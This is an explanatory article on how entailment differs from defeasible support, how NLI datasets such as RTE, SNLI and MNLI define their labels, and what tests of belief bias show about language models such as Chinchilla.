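# Can language models tell what an argument proves from what it only supports?

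## What is the difference between proving a conclusion and supporting it?

An argument offers some statements, its premises, as reasons to accept another statement, its conclusion. In a mathematical proof, the conclusion must be true if the premises are, and logicians say that the premises entail it. In most everyday arguments, the premises do not guarantee the conclusion. A doctor who infers an illness from a rash has good reason for the diagnosis but may still be wrong, so the premises only support it.

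According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, philosophers since Aristotle have studied reasoning that supports a conclusion without proving it, and artificial intelligence researchers took it up from the 1960s on, when they wanted programs to draw everyday conclusions. The distinction between support and proof now also matters for language models, because people ask them to write arguments, check them and judge between them. A model will present good guesses as certainties if it mistakes support for proof, and it will reject a lot of good medical and legal reasoning if it accepts only proof.

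A language model is a computer program that predicts text. From a huge body of writing, it has learned how likely each token (a word or part of a word) is to come next after a given passage. To answer a question, it picks a likely next token, adds it to the passage and repeats the process, as Floridi, Morley and colleagues explain in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025). If a user adds an instruction such as "let's think step by step", the model tends to write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer, and its accuracy on problems with several steps goes up. A reasoning model is one trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Floridi and colleagues argue that the output only resembles reasoning, while other researchers hold that models form an implicit picture of the world and can draw inferences within it. Researchers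 can test which arguments a model labels as proofs without settling that dispute, by giving it arguments and comparing its labels with the right ones.

### Entailment and the search for a counterexample

Here are two arguments that differ in a single word:

- All patients with this rash have measles. Ana has the rash. So Ana has measles.
- Most patients with this rash have measles. Ana has the rash. So Ana has measles.

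An argument is valid when its premises entail its conclusion, meaning that the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. Testing for validity means looking for a counterexample, which is a possible situation in which every premise is true and the conclusion is false. One counterexample shows that the argument is not valid.

The "most" argument has a counterexample in which ten patients have the rash, nine of them have measles, and Ana is the one who doesn't. In the "all" argument, if Ana has the rash but not measles, then at least one patient with the rash does not have measles, which makes the first premise false. The conclusion can't be false unless a premise is also false, so there is no counterexample and the argument is valid.

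Strictly speaking, the premises could be true and Ana could still be free of measles, because she might be a visitor and not a patient. Adding "Ana is a patient", which everyone took for granted, fixes this. This is an unstated premise, one that an argument needs but leaves out. Ordinary arguments have many of them. Adding one is harmless here, but a reader could make any argument valid by adding premises. Even the "most" argument becomes valid with the extra premise "if most patients with the rash have measles, then Ana has measles", but nobody has a reason to believe that premise. People have long disagreed about which premises a reader may fairly supply.

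Besides searching for a situation, another way to produce a counterexample, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence*, is to find an argument of the same form with plainly true premises and a plainly false conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: all popes live at the Vatican, John Paul II lived at the Vatican, so John Paul II was a pope. The premises and conclusion are true and the reasoning looks good, but the argument has the same form as this one: all basketballs are round, the Earth is round, so the Earth is a basketball.

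Many logicians hold that an argument is valid only if its form alone guarantees the conclusion, whatever its particular words mean. On that view, "Juan is a bachelor, so he is not married" is not valid, because it depends on the meaning of "bachelor". On the definition above it is valid, since no situation makes the premise true and the conclusion false. Many philosophers also think water could not have been anything other than H₂O, which would make the step from "this is water" to "this is H₂O" valid on the same definition. Yet few would say the conclusion follows by logic, since chemists had to discover that water is H₂O. Anyone who writes test questions in ordinary language has to decide which answers to mark as correct in cases like these.

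Validity depends on the link between premises and conclusion, not on whether either is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this example: if all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time machine, then all toasters are time machines. The argument is valid even though its premises and conclusion are false. A sound argument is a valid one whose premises are all true, so its conclusion is also true. The "all" argument about Ana is valid but almost certainly not sound, because other illnesses cause rashes that look like the measles rash. In everyday English, a "valid point" is just a reasonable one, and a person or model asked only "is this argument valid?" may take the word in that looser sense.

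### Support comes in degrees

Support is the degree to which premises, if true, make a conclusion likely or reasonable without guaranteeing it. Many logicians measure it with conditional probability. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, P[C | D] = r means that premises D support conclusion C to degree r, where r lies between 0 and 1. One can picture r as the fraction of possible situations with true premises in which the conclusion is also true. When the premises entail the conclusion, r is 1.

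The word "most" does not specify r. The premise is true whether 51 or 99 of 100 patients with the rash have measles. Ana's doctor would treat these as very different situations. The argument is much stronger at 99 than at 51, but it is invalid in both cases because at least one patient with the rash does not have measles, and that patient could be Ana.

People also use "support" in two senses, and evidence can support a hypothesis in one sense but not the other. *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore* distinguishes evidence that makes a hypothesis more probable than it was from evidence on which the hypothesis is probable enough to accept. Suppose Ana has a rash, and that one person in 10,000 in her town has measles, but one in five of those with the rash has it. The rash makes measles 2,000 times more likely, but Ana still probably doesn't have it. The rash also lowers the probability that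 she is free of measles from 99.99% to 80%, so it counts against that hypothesis even though the hypothesis is still probably true. It therefore matters whether an experimenter asks "does this strengthen the conclusion?" or "is the conclusion probably true?"

A proof or a counterexample can settle whether an argument is valid, but nothing equivalent can settle how strongly an argument supports its conclusion. *Validity and Soundness*, a logic textbook from Open Education Alberta, says there is no agreed standard for evaluating arguments that support their conclusions without proving them. The rules of probability limit which probabilities can be assigned together, but they seldom determine how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. Tests of how well a model judges support therefore rely more on human opinion than tests of validity do.

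An invalid argument can give more reason to believe its conclusion than a valid one, because the valid argument's premises may be doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) explains that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can be as large as the sum of its premises' uncertainties, but no larger. Suppose a doctor is 90% sure that all patients with a certain rash have measles and 95% sure that Ana has that rash. The uncertainties are 10% and 5%, so the valid argument guarantees only that the probability that Ana has measles is at least 85%. Now suppose the doctor is certain that 95% of patients with the rash have measles and that Ana has the rash, and knows nothing else relevant. The argument from these premises is invalid, but it makes it 95% likely that Ana has measles.

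### What new information can do

A reliable blood test now finds no sign of measles in Ana. Add that to each argument as a third premise.

The "all" argument is still valid. If every patient with the rash has measles and Ana has the rash, then Ana has measles, and the blood test was wrong. Logicians call this property monotonicity, meaning that whatever follows from a set of premises also follows from any larger set that contains them. A new premise can only rule situations out, so if there was no counterexample before, there is none among those that remain. Even adding "Ana does not have measles" would not undo the entailment, though the premises could then no longer all be true together.

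After the blood test, a sensible doctor would give up both the diagnosis and the first premise, that the rash is a perfect sign of measles. As the philosopher John Pollock points out in *Defeasible Reasoning*, a person cannot rationally drop the conclusion of a deductive argument without dropping at least one of its premises.

With the "most" argument, the doctor has to withdraw only the conclusion and can keep both premises. Most patients with the rash do have measles, and Ana does have the rash, but she is one of the exceptions.

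An inference that supports its conclusion without proving it is defeasible, meaning that it is reasonable but further information can overturn it. The term comes from the philosophy of law, where H. L. A. Hart introduced it in the late 1940s. Hart argued that a claim that a contract exists can meet every condition in the standard definition and still fail because of some exceptional circumstance. Pollock argues that people could hardly get through a day without defeasible inferences. Someone who drops a set of keys expects them to fall, although a tornado could carry them off. Someone who reads 2:45 on one clock tower, then turns round and reads 2:45 on another, will report that the clocks agree, which assumes that the first clock did not jump while nobody was looking. Such inferences can be wrong even when the evidence is true and plentiful, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's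 *Confirmation* (2013) cites missed medical diagnoses as an example.

Information that overturns a defeasible inference is called a defeater, and Pollock distinguished two kinds. A rebutting defeater, such as Ana's blood test, is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater removes the premises' support for the conclusion without giving any reason to think the conclusion is false. Suppose the doctor learns that Ana takes a drug that produces exactly this rash in everyone who uses it. Ana would have the rash with or without measles, so the rash is no longer evidence of measles, though she might still have it.

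A defeater can itself be defeated. In Pollock's example, a person who has seen many swans, all white, concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then says that some are not. His testimony rebuts the conclusion, so the person should give it up. Then Simon, whom the person knows to be reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. This doesn't show that Herbert is wrong about swans, but it undercuts the inference from his testimony, so the original conclusion stands again. Deductive arguments can't be defeated and reinstated in this way. To judge a defeasible argument, a reader has to know what else is known.

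### What happens when steps form a chain

A long argument uses the conclusion of one step as a premise of the next. If every step is an entailment, the opening premises entail the first result, that result entails the next, and so on, so the opening premises entail the final conclusion no matter how many steps there are.

Support does not pass along a chain as reliably as proof does. In *Dwindling Confirmation*, Roche and Shogenji show this with a pack of cards. Learning that a card is a heart doubles the chance that it is a red jack, from 1 in 26 to 1 in 13. Learning that a card is a red jack doubles the chance that it is a diamond, from 1 in 4 to 1 in 2, yet no heart is a diamond. The same can happen when the support is strong. In a standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) uses, Tweety is a penguin. This entails that Tweety is a bird,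 which is a good reason to think that Tweety flies, but penguins do not fly.

In some chains of support, each statement affects the later ones only through the statement in between. Reports of reports are often like this. If Jones says that Smith said that something happened, Jones's words bear on the event only through what Smith said. Roche and Shogenji prove that in such a chain the opening evidence raises the probability of every later statement but supports each one less than the one before, as long as no link is an entailment in either direction. The result holds on all thirteen measures of support that they collect from the literature. If a statement also affects later ones directly, support can instead grow along the chain, as they show with a card example.

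How much a chain of likely steps can lose is a matter of multiplication. By the rules of probability, the chance that two statements are both true is the chance of one times the chance of the other given the first. Take an argument of ten steps, each of which has a 95% chance of being right if all the earlier ones are right. The chance that all ten are right is

0.95 × 0.95 × … × 0.95 = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60,

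or about 60%. Twenty such steps leave about 36%. For the ten-step argument to hold as a whole with a probability of 95%, each step would have to be about 99.5% likely. If every step were an entailment, each factor would be 1 and the product would be 1 too.

Each 95% is the chance that a step holds if the earlier steps do, so this calculation does not assume that the steps are independent. The 60% is the chance that the whole argument holds. The conclusion may be more likely than that to be true, because it can be true even if a step is wrong, as when a pupil makes two errors that cancel out.

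When premises entail a conclusion, the steps of the argument add no uncertainty, but doubts about the premises can still add up. If a valid argument relies on ten premises, each 95% likely, the conclusion's probability can be as low as 50% under the limit on uncertainty given earlier. A critic of a valid argument needs to check only the premises, but if the steps are merely likely, a reader can accept every premise and still have reason to doubt the conclusion.

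An extreme case is the lottery paradox, which Pollock discusses. A fair lottery has a million tickets, one of which will win. For each ticket, there is an excellent argument that it will lose. Together, these conclusions imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false. Conclusions can be combined freely only when the premises entail them rather than merely support them.

### Three ways to mistake an argument for a proof

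People can mistake a believable conclusion for a proved one. Believability, which some researchers call plausibility, is how true a conclusion seems regardless of the premises. The course text *Philosophy 112* gives this example: some ducks are birds, no birds are mammals, so no ducks are mammals. The premises and conclusion are all true. But the premises mention only some ducks, and if the other ducks were mammals, the premises would still be true and the conclusion false. A reader who already knows that ducks are not mammals can easily miss this. Judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable also leads to the opposite mistake, as when people call the argument about toasters invalid because its conclusion is ridiculous.

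Another mistake is to treat strong support as proof. If 99 in 100 patients with a particular rash have measles, and Ana has the rash, then she very probably has measles. Someone who concludes that she must have measles is treating a small chance of being wrong as no chance. People can make this mistake whatever they believed about Ana beforehand.

The remaining mistake is to treat what a speaker suggests as something the words entail. When a nurse says, "Some of the patients on this ward have measles," most listeners infer that some do not. But the sentence would still be true if every patient had measles, so it does not entail "not all". The nurse could add "in fact, all of them do" without contradiction. The listeners have made a pragmatic inference, which means they took the speaker to mean something that the words do not strictly entail.

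New information can overturn a pragmatic inference, just as it can overturn the "most" argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some linguists and philosophers analyse pragmatic inferences as defeasible reasoning. But the two rely on different knowledge. A doctor uses facts about rashes to infer that Ana has measles, while a listener relies on a habit of conversation to infer that some patients are well, since a nurse who knew that everyone was ill would normally have said so.

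Because the three mistakes have different causes, an experiment on one of them is not evidence about the others. To test whether believability sways a model, researchers might replace the ducks and mammals with invented words, so that the conclusion is neither believable nor unbelievable. A model could label all of those arguments correctly and still accept "most" where a proof needs "all". It could also get "most" right every time and still wrongly conclude from the nurse's remark that somebody on the ward is healthy.

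## What do inference datasets mean by "entailment"?

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. The model's score is usually the share of pairs on which its label matches the one people gave. A high score is good evidence that the model recognises strict entailment only if those people applied the logician's definition of it, but nobody gave them that definition for the best-known datasets.

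### From "most likely true" to "definitely true"

The modern form of the task dates from 2005, when Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini organised the Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE) challenge for PASCAL, a European research network. They wanted a single test of an ability that many language programs need. For example, a program answering the question "What does Peugeot manufacture?" should be able to get "cars" from a sentence about a visit to Peugeot's newly renovated car factory. In PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), the organisers said that a text entails a hypothesis if people would typically infer the hypothesis from it, using common background knowledge. They wrote that relating this definition to the logician's notion of entailment was beyond the scope of the challenge. They told annotators to accept inferences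 that were very probable but not certain, and to avoid pairs for which the probability was not clearly very high.

Later versions were more explicit about probability. In NIST's guidelines for the seventh challenge, *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011), the standard definition is that a human reader would infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true". *Recognizing textual entailment* (Dagan and Magnini, 2009) describes the task as finding what a reader can plausibly infer. The entailment label in RTE was always meant to cover strong support as well as strict entailment.

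Each RTE dataset had fewer than a thousand examples, too few to train a neural network. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), Bowman, Angeli and colleagues introduced a much larger one, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), with 570,152 pairs. They paid about 2,500 online workers to read a photo's caption, without seeing the photo, and write three new captions "using only the caption and what you know about the world". One had to be definitely true, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the examples in the instructions were "There are animals outdoors" (definitely true) and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (might be true). The definitely true captions were labeled entailment, and the ones that might be true were labeled neutral.

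Captions describe only visible scenes, so Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) collected another 433,000 pairs for the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI), presented in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. The pairs come from ten kinds of speech and writing, including telephone calls, fiction and government reports. Workers again wrote one sentence that was "definitely correct", one that "might be correct" and one that was definitely incorrect, and they could again use their knowledge of the world. The paper describes an entailed hypothesis as "necessarily true or appropriate whenever the premise is true". "Necessarily true" sounds like strict entailment, but "or appropriate" could cover much more.

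Researchers still use both datasets. *Lost in Inference* (2024), for instance, evaluates large language models on SNLI's 10,000 development pairs and MNLI's validation pairs. Other datasets apply similar labels to text from new fields, as ContractNLI does with contracts.

### How a likely inference gets an entailment label

One RTE text says that two suspects belonged to a gang involved in a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, Juan Jesús Posadas Ocampo. The hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. The organisers pointed out that the text doesn't prove this, because he could have been wounded in May 1993 and died of his wounds in 1994. They still marked the pair as true, because the text seems to imply that he died in the shootout and few readers would consider another possibility.

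The SNLI workers had stricter instructions, but the dataset still contains similar pairs. In one, the premise "A boy hits a ball, with a bat" is labelled as entailing the hypothesis "The kid is playing in a baseball game", but the boy could be practising in his garden or playing cricket. *Uncertain Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) reports that when people were asked how likely the hypothesis was given the premise, their average answer was 78%.

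Both inferences would be valid with an extra premise, such as "any boy who hits a ball with a bat is playing in a baseball game". The instructions let workers draw such premises from "what you know about the world", with no standard for how reliable that knowledge has to be. A worker needs to know that dogs are animals to get from "two dogs" to "animals", and nobody would object to that. It is also knowledge about the world that boys with bats are often playing baseball, but this has plenty of exceptions. A worker who pictures the most typical scene can honestly believe that both hypotheses are definitely true.

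### Should annotators separate entailment from other inferences?

The RTE definition met with objections in its first year. According to *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019), Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch argued in 2005 that the organisers should limit how much world knowledge an inference could use. They also wanted annotators to distinguish entailment from conversational implicature and conventional implicature. A conversational implicature is a pragmatic inference, such as the one from "some of the patients" to "not all of them". A conventional implicature is something a speaker conveys alongside the main claim. *When Truth Matters* (Gubelmann, Kalouli and colleagues, 2023) discusses the sentence "Bern, the capital of Switzerland, is the largest city of the country". A listener who replies "that's not true" is denying that Bern is the largest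 city, not that it is the capital, although Switzerland has no official capital.

Christopher Manning, a computer scientist at Stanford, replied in 2006 that the task should be natural for people without training in logic. Manning argued that programs work with ordinary language, so they should learn the inferences people make in practical settings, including pragmatic ones. *Robust Textual Inference* (Manning, 2006), a talk from that year, described the goal as drawing conclusions from a text "as a human would", using whatever common sense that takes.

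Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch disagreed with Manning less about what entailment is than about what to measure, and both sides preferred to call the task "inference". The better proposal depends on the use. A search engine that gave no date for the cardinal's death would be useless, and annotators who had to check every pair for far-fetched counterexamples would be slow and probably make mistakes. But someone who wants to know whether a model can tell proof from support needs the distinction that Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch asked for, and can't recover it from a label that covers both. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski report that the field never formally settled the question but moved clearly towards Manning's side. Researchers later built separate datasets for some other kinds of inference, such as defeasible NLI for inferences that new information can weaken and IMPPRES for pragmatic ones.

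### Do SNLI and MNLI aim at proof?

Some researchers took the word "definitely" in the instructions to mean that the newer datasets were meant to be about proof, even though the word "entailment" was falling out of favour. In the 2023 paper, Gubelmann and colleagues argue that MNLI seems meant to collect deductively valid pairs. They reason that if a hypothesis has to be definitely correct about whatever the premise describes, it must be true whenever the premise is. On their view, the instructions allow world knowledge only so that pairs can rely on unstated premises that nobody would dispute. Gubelmann's group later said the same of SNLI.

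The pairs often fall short of that goal. MNLI takes its premises at random from its sources with little filtering, so some are questions, commands or fragments. The premise "Did Loral harm national security?" is labeled as contradicting "National security was not in danger", and the fragment "The kids" is labeled as contradicting "The adults". Gubelmann and colleagues point out that a question is neither true nor false, so it cannot entail or contradict anything in the logical sense.

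Ordinary statements cause trouble too. Gubelmann, Niklaus and Handschuh's *A Philosophically-Informed Contribution to the Generalization Problem of Neural Natural Language Inference* (2022) gives the example of a speaker who asks a friend, "have I not said to you all along that I have no proofs". MNLI labels this as contradicting the hypothesis that the speaker has always had the proof. But someone can say they have no proof while having it, so the label makes sense only if the speaker was telling the truth, as a listener would normally assume. The paper concludes from such cases that MNLI is about defeasible reasoning, whatever its instructions suggest.

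These two verdicts are compatible because one is about the designers' instructions and the other is about the workers' answers. The designers told the workers to be certain, and the workers were as certain as people usually are when they describe a photo or follow a conversation.

### Disagreement and degrees

Annotators often disagree about labels, which suggests that "entailment" doesn't have one clear meaning. Bowman and colleagues asked four more people to label each pair in about a tenth of SNLI, making five labels per pair with the original writer's. At least three of the five agreed on 98% of the pairs, but all five agreed on only 58%. The figures for MNLI are almost identical. Even when all five agree on entailment, the hypothesis may not strictly follow from the premise. All five chose entailment for a premise about a soccer game "with multiple males playing" and the hypothesis "Some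 men are playing a sport", though the males could have been boys.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether disagreement might just be carelessness. They took 100 pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI, MNLI and an RTE dataset, and showed each pair to 50 people. Each person rated the pair on a slider that ran from "definitely not true" to "definitely true" instead of choosing a label. They then removed unreliable raters and a few pairs with too few ratings, which left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

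People's ratings of a pair should cluster around one value if they broadly agree but make random slips, and around more than one if they understand the pair in different ways. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted both a single bell curve and a mixture of several to part of the ratings, then checked which better predicted the rest. Most pairs had a single cluster, but 20% had a substantial second one. In one of these, people disagreed about whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully, and in another, about whether a person who confesses to something must have done it. A majority vote would hide this disagreement by giving each pair a single "correct" label.

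In a follow-up, raters disagreed more when they had more context. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 when they compared single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for whole paragraphs. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this result exploratory, since longer texts are also more tiring to judge. They asked raters how likely the hypothesis was and did not tell them to look for counterexamples. That instruction might remove some of the disagreement about likelihood, but disagreement about what "swat" means would remain, because people who understand a word differently will also disagree about which situations are counterexamples.

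Chen and colleagues asked people to estimate the probability of the hypothesis given the premise for 61,597 SNLI pairs, and averaged two or three answers per pair. In the training data, the average was 93% for pairs labeled entailment, 43% for neutral and 2% for contradiction. The labels therefore track how likely people find the hypothesis, but the probabilities vary widely within a label. For the premise "A man is singing into a microphone", SNLI labels both "A man performs a song" and "A man is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium" as neutral, but the first scored 95% and the second 0.6%.

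The neutral pair at 95% scored well above the baseball pair, which is labeled entailment but scored 78%. So the entailment label marks neither strict entailment nor everything above some fixed level of support. With so few raters, each pair's score is rough, but the way Bowman and colleagues collected the data makes such reversals likely. For the nine-tenths of SNLI's pairs that never went to extra annotators, the label reflects only whether a worker was trying to write a caption that was definitely true or one that might be.

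### Three logical readings of the labels

Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Reverse-engineering NLI*, approached the problem from the other end and asked which logical relations a model learns from the SNLI labels. They complain that earlier researchers had talked about logic or "deductive validity" without specifying which notion they meant. They therefore wrote out three candidate readings, where *a* is the premise and *b* the hypothesis:

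| Reading | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material conditional | a → b | a → ¬b | ¬(a → b) ∧ ¬(a → ¬b) |
| Strict conditional | □(a → b) | □(a → ¬b) | ◇(a ∧ b) ∧ ◇(a ∧ ¬b) |
| Existential import | ◇a ∧ □(a → b) | ◇a ∧ □(a → ¬b) | (□¬a ∨ ◇(a ∧ b)) ∧ (□¬a ∨ ◇(a ∧ ¬b)) |

The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or". The arrow → is the material conditional, the "if … then" of elementary logic, and *a* → *b* is false only when *a* is true and *b* is false. The box □ means "in every possible situation", and the diamond ◇ means "in at least one possible situation".

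The material-conditional reading can be ruled out without an experiment, because it leaves no pair of sentences neutral. Suppose the premise (a) is that a man is holding a small child, and the hypothesis (b) is that he is holding his daughter. This pair should be neutral, so a → b and a → ¬b should both be false. But a → b is false only if he is holding a child and not his daughter, and a → ¬b is false only if he is holding his daughter. Both can't be the case, so at least one of the conditionals is true and the pair counts as an entailment or a contradiction. The same argument applies to any two sentences. The material conditional depends only on what is actually the case, while "might be true" is about what could be. Blanck and colleagues nevertheless found two published papers that define the labels using the material conditional.

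On the strict-conditional reading, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible situation where the premise is true, which matches the definition of validity. A pair is neutral if the premise could be true with the hypothesis true and could also be true with it false. The existential-import reading adds that a premise must be possible to entail or contradict anything. The two readings therefore differ only over impossible premises. An impossible premise entails and contradicts everything on the strict-conditional reading, because no situation makes it true, but is neutral towards everything on the existential-import reading. Blanck and colleagues expected the existential-import reading to fit SNLI better because SNLI's premises are captions of real photos, and anything photographed must be possible.

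To test this, they derived new pairs from labelled ones. The simplest method is to swap the two sentences of a contradiction. For example, SNLI pairs the caption "A brown dog is running across the snowy ground" with the contradictory "A dog is asleep", and the swap makes "A dog is asleep" the premise. On the strict-conditional reading, the swapped pair must also be a contradiction, because if no situation makes both sentences true, their order doesn't matter. On the existential-import reading, the swapped pair is only guaranteed not to be an entailment, because the new premise might be impossible, which would make the pair neutral.

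Blanck and colleagues trained a model based on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on SNLI and extra pairs written by a version of DeepSeek-R1. They tested it on 3,023 swapped contradictions whose originals it had labelled correctly. The model labelled 79.5% of them as contradictions, 20.1% as neutral and 0.4% as entailments, so the strict-conditional prediction held in 79.5% of cases and the existential-import prediction in 99.6%. They take this and similar results as signs that the existential-import reading fits the model better.

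The existential-import prediction is easier to satisfy because it allows either of two labels, while the strict-conditional prediction allows only one. A model that picked labels at random would satisfy the existential-import prediction about 67% of the time and the strict-conditional prediction about 33%. Any answer that satisfies the strict-conditional prediction also satisfies the existential-import one, so the existential-import percentage could not have been lower than the strict-conditional percentage. The model also seldom chose entailment for any swapped pair, doing so for 8.4% of swapped entailments and 12.8% of swapped neutral pairs.

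The existential-import reading also doesn't explain why the model called 20.1% of the swapped pairs neutral. On that reading, a swapped contradiction is neutral only if its new premise is impossible. A dog can be asleep, so the pair with that premise isn't neutral. The two readings give the same labels whenever both sentences are possible, which they nearly always are in descriptions of everyday scenes, so most of the model's neutral labels are mistakes on either reading.

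Wording probably accounts for some of these. Blanck and colleagues checked 50 of the pairs that the model had labelled neutral. In 25 of them, the premise had a phrase like "the man" and the hypothesis one like "a man", which sounds like somebody else. The same was true of only 8 of 50 pairs labelled as contradictions. Bowman and colleagues had met this problem when they designed SNLI. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both are about the same boat. The choice of training data also mattered, as the model labelled 87.3% of the swapped pairs as contradictions when the extra pairs came from Llama 3.3 instead of DeepSeek-R1.

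Entailment is strict under both surviving readings, so comparing them can't show whether annotators also used the label for strong support. Another derived test is more relevant. It links a caption to a third sentence through two entailment labels, and only strict entailment is sure to hold across both steps. The model chose entailment for 96.8% of these pairs. That is consistent with strict entailment, but also with steps that are only very likely, since two such steps still lead to a likely conclusion.

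Two of the researchers also labelled 20 chained pairs by hand, covering various combinations of labels. In 5 of them, the label they agreed on was not one the rules allowed. In one case, the rules required a caption about a man getting his feet wet in front of a wall to entail that a man is outdoors. The researchers chose neutral, presumably because he might have been indoors. Either someone had labelled a step as entailment when it was only likely, or one of the labels was a mistake.

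The formulas also don't specify which situations count as possible. Blanck and colleagues suggest counting only those similar enough to the real world, because people can use their knowledge of it in NLI. But "similar enough" is vague. If it covers only situations in which every boy with a bat is in a baseball game, the baseball inference has no counterexample. This has the same effect as adding a convenient unstated premise.

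### Guessing the label without the premise

A model can also get many labels right without comparing the two sentences. To measure this, researchers train a hypothesis-only baseline, a model that is given only the hypothesis, not the premise. Entailment is a relation between the two, so this model cannot be recognising it. If it still does better than guessing, the hypotheses must contain clues to their labels.

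Hypotheses can reveal their labels because of how people write them. The quickest way to write a definitely false caption is to negate the original, and Williams and colleagues noticed that MNLI hypotheses with a negation are more often contradictions. Another easy method is to say that someone is asleep. Blanck and colleagues picked ten SNLI captions on which annotators had agreed completely, and the ten contradictory captions include "A dog is asleep", "A young female is asleep" and "a girl is dead". A model that has seen enough of these can label "The man is sleeping" as a contradiction without seeing the premise.

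In Blanck and colleagues' tests, the RoBERTa-based model scored 90.7 out of 100 on SNLI with both sentences and about 70 with the hypothesis alone. (The score, F1, combines how often the model is right when it uses a label with how many of that label's pairs it finds. Random guessing gets about 33.) The hypothesis alone can reveal even more about the label when a language model wrote the pairs. On pairs from Llama 3.3, the same model scored 97.4 with both sentences, and the hypothesis-only version scored about 86. Hypotheses also contain clues to the probabilities that Chen and colleagues collected. A model's predictions correlated at 0.63 with people's answers when it read both sentences and at 0.41 when it read only the hypothesis.

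The full model's 21-point gain over the baseline on SNLI must come from using the premise, so a strong baseline doesn't show that the model ignores it. But a model can use the premise and still rely on a shortcut, such as predicting entailment whenever the two sentences share most of their words. McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS to detect this, with pairs like "The nurse thanked the patient" and "The patient thanked the nurse", which have the same words but different meanings. In the studies that Gubelmann and colleagues reviewed in 2022, ordinary NLI models scored only 61 to 64% on HANS, where guessing would score 50%. This shows that a model could do well on the standard datasets without having learned the general relation. Those models were far smaller than current ones, so the result is weak evidence about what models can do now.

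### What a high score is evidence of

A model that scores 90% on SNLI without relying on clues in the hypotheses can predict what people will conclude from an everyday description. Many of these conclusions follow strictly from the description. For example, "A man in a white shirt taking a picture" entails "A man takes a picture", and Chen and colleagues' raters gave that pair 100%. A model that often missed such pairs could not score well, so a high score is some evidence that it recognises simple entailments.

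On pairs like the one about the boy with the bat, a model that looked for a counterexample would find one, answer "neutral" and lose a mark, while a model that treated a likely conclusion as proved would gain the mark. The dataset rewards the mistake that a test of strict entailment should catch, and two models with the same high score could differ completely in how they handle strict entailment. None of these studies counted how many of the entailment pairs have counterexamples, so nobody can correct the scores for this.

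SNLI and MNLI also contain few arguments that would easily test the distinction. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis (2019), cited by Gubelmann and colleagues, argue that the two datasets cover neither strict logical inference nor quantifiers, which are words such as "all", "some" and "most". A model could label nearly every caption correctly without treating "all patients with this rash" differently from "most patients with this rash". Because the premises describe ordinary scenes, the datasets rarely include valid arguments with absurd conclusions, such as the conclusion that all toasters are time machines. A model that simply favoured believable conclusions would therefore seldom get an answer wrong as a result. Detecting that habit requires valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions or invalid arguments with believable ones.

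## Do models call an argument valid because they believe its conclusion?

People often call an argument valid because they believe its conclusion. In 1983, the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people whether syllogisms were valid. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, each relating two groups with "all", "some", "no" or "some … not". The participants' answers depended heavily on whether they believed the conclusion, a tendency now known as belief bias.

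Many people accept that if all students read, and some people who read also write essays, then some students write essays. Far fewer accept that if all students read, and some people who read are professors, then some students are professors. The two arguments have the same form, and both are invalid, because the readers who write essays or are professors might not include any students.

### The first tests on language models

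In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (2022), Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues asked whether language models have the same bias. By their account of the 1983 study, people accepted about 90% of arguments with believable conclusions, valid or not. They rejected most arguments with unbelievable conclusions, though validity affected those judgments more.

The researchers wrote new syllogisms because a model might have seen the published ones in training. Some had believable conclusions, such as "all guns are dangerous things", some had unbelievable ones, such as "all dangerous things are guns", and the rest used invented words like "zoct" and "spuff". The researchers gave the syllogisms to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, and measured whether each argument raised the probability of the answer "valid" more than that of "invalid".

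Chinchilla's answers followed the human pattern. It called most arguments with believable conclusions valid and most with unbelievable conclusions invalid, while actual validity had a smaller effect. It also called most arguments with invented words valid. This suggests that it accepted arguments by default and rejected those with false conclusions, rather than accepting arguments because their conclusions were true.

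The bias also depended on how the researchers asked the question. When they asked Chinchilla to pick a valid conclusion from a list of all the possible ones, it was right 70–80% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and believability made little difference. So its poor results on single arguments don't show that it was unable to use an argument's form. People are also less biased when they compare arguments than when they judge one at a time. Showing Chinchilla a few solved examples with invented words reduced its bias on single arguments but left much of it in place.

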